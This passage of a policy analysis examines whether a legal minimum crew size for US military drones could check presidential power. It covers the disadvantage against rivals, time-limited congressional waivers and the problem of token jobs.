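Rivals without such rules could gain an advantage, but its size depends on the rule. A rival that had the same 1,000 drones with full-time crews could use all of them on the first day, while the United States could use only 400. The gap would close once the reservists arrived. A legal minimum of 10 people per drone would put the United States at a lasting disadvantage. If each drone needed only 3 people, then with 10,000 crew members each, a rival could operate 3,333 drones and the United States 1,000. Requiring a vote in Congress would take time but would not reduce the number of drones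 or crews.

Forethought expects competition of this kind to push armed forces to adopt AI without adequate safeguards, especially in a crisis. The same pressure would lead a president to seek waivers from any staffing rule. Congress would probably grant them, since it has loosened earlier rules on troop numbers and aircraft carriers. Waivers that expired after 20 or 30 days unless Congress renewed them would be safer than permanent ones, because emergencies tend to last. Murphy's office counted 39 in effect when it wrote its summary, some dating to the 1970s.

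If a minimum-crew law creates token jobs, a president can suspend it without losing any military capability. Once a drone needs only 3 people, the other 7 are there only because the law requires them. In 1990, by contrast, the Army needed reservists because it had almost nobody else to purify water or handle prisoners, and no presidential order could have changed that. A minimum crew with token jobs works only as a requirement for permission, which Congress could impose directly, by requiring a vote, without keeping 7,000 people in unnecessary jobs.
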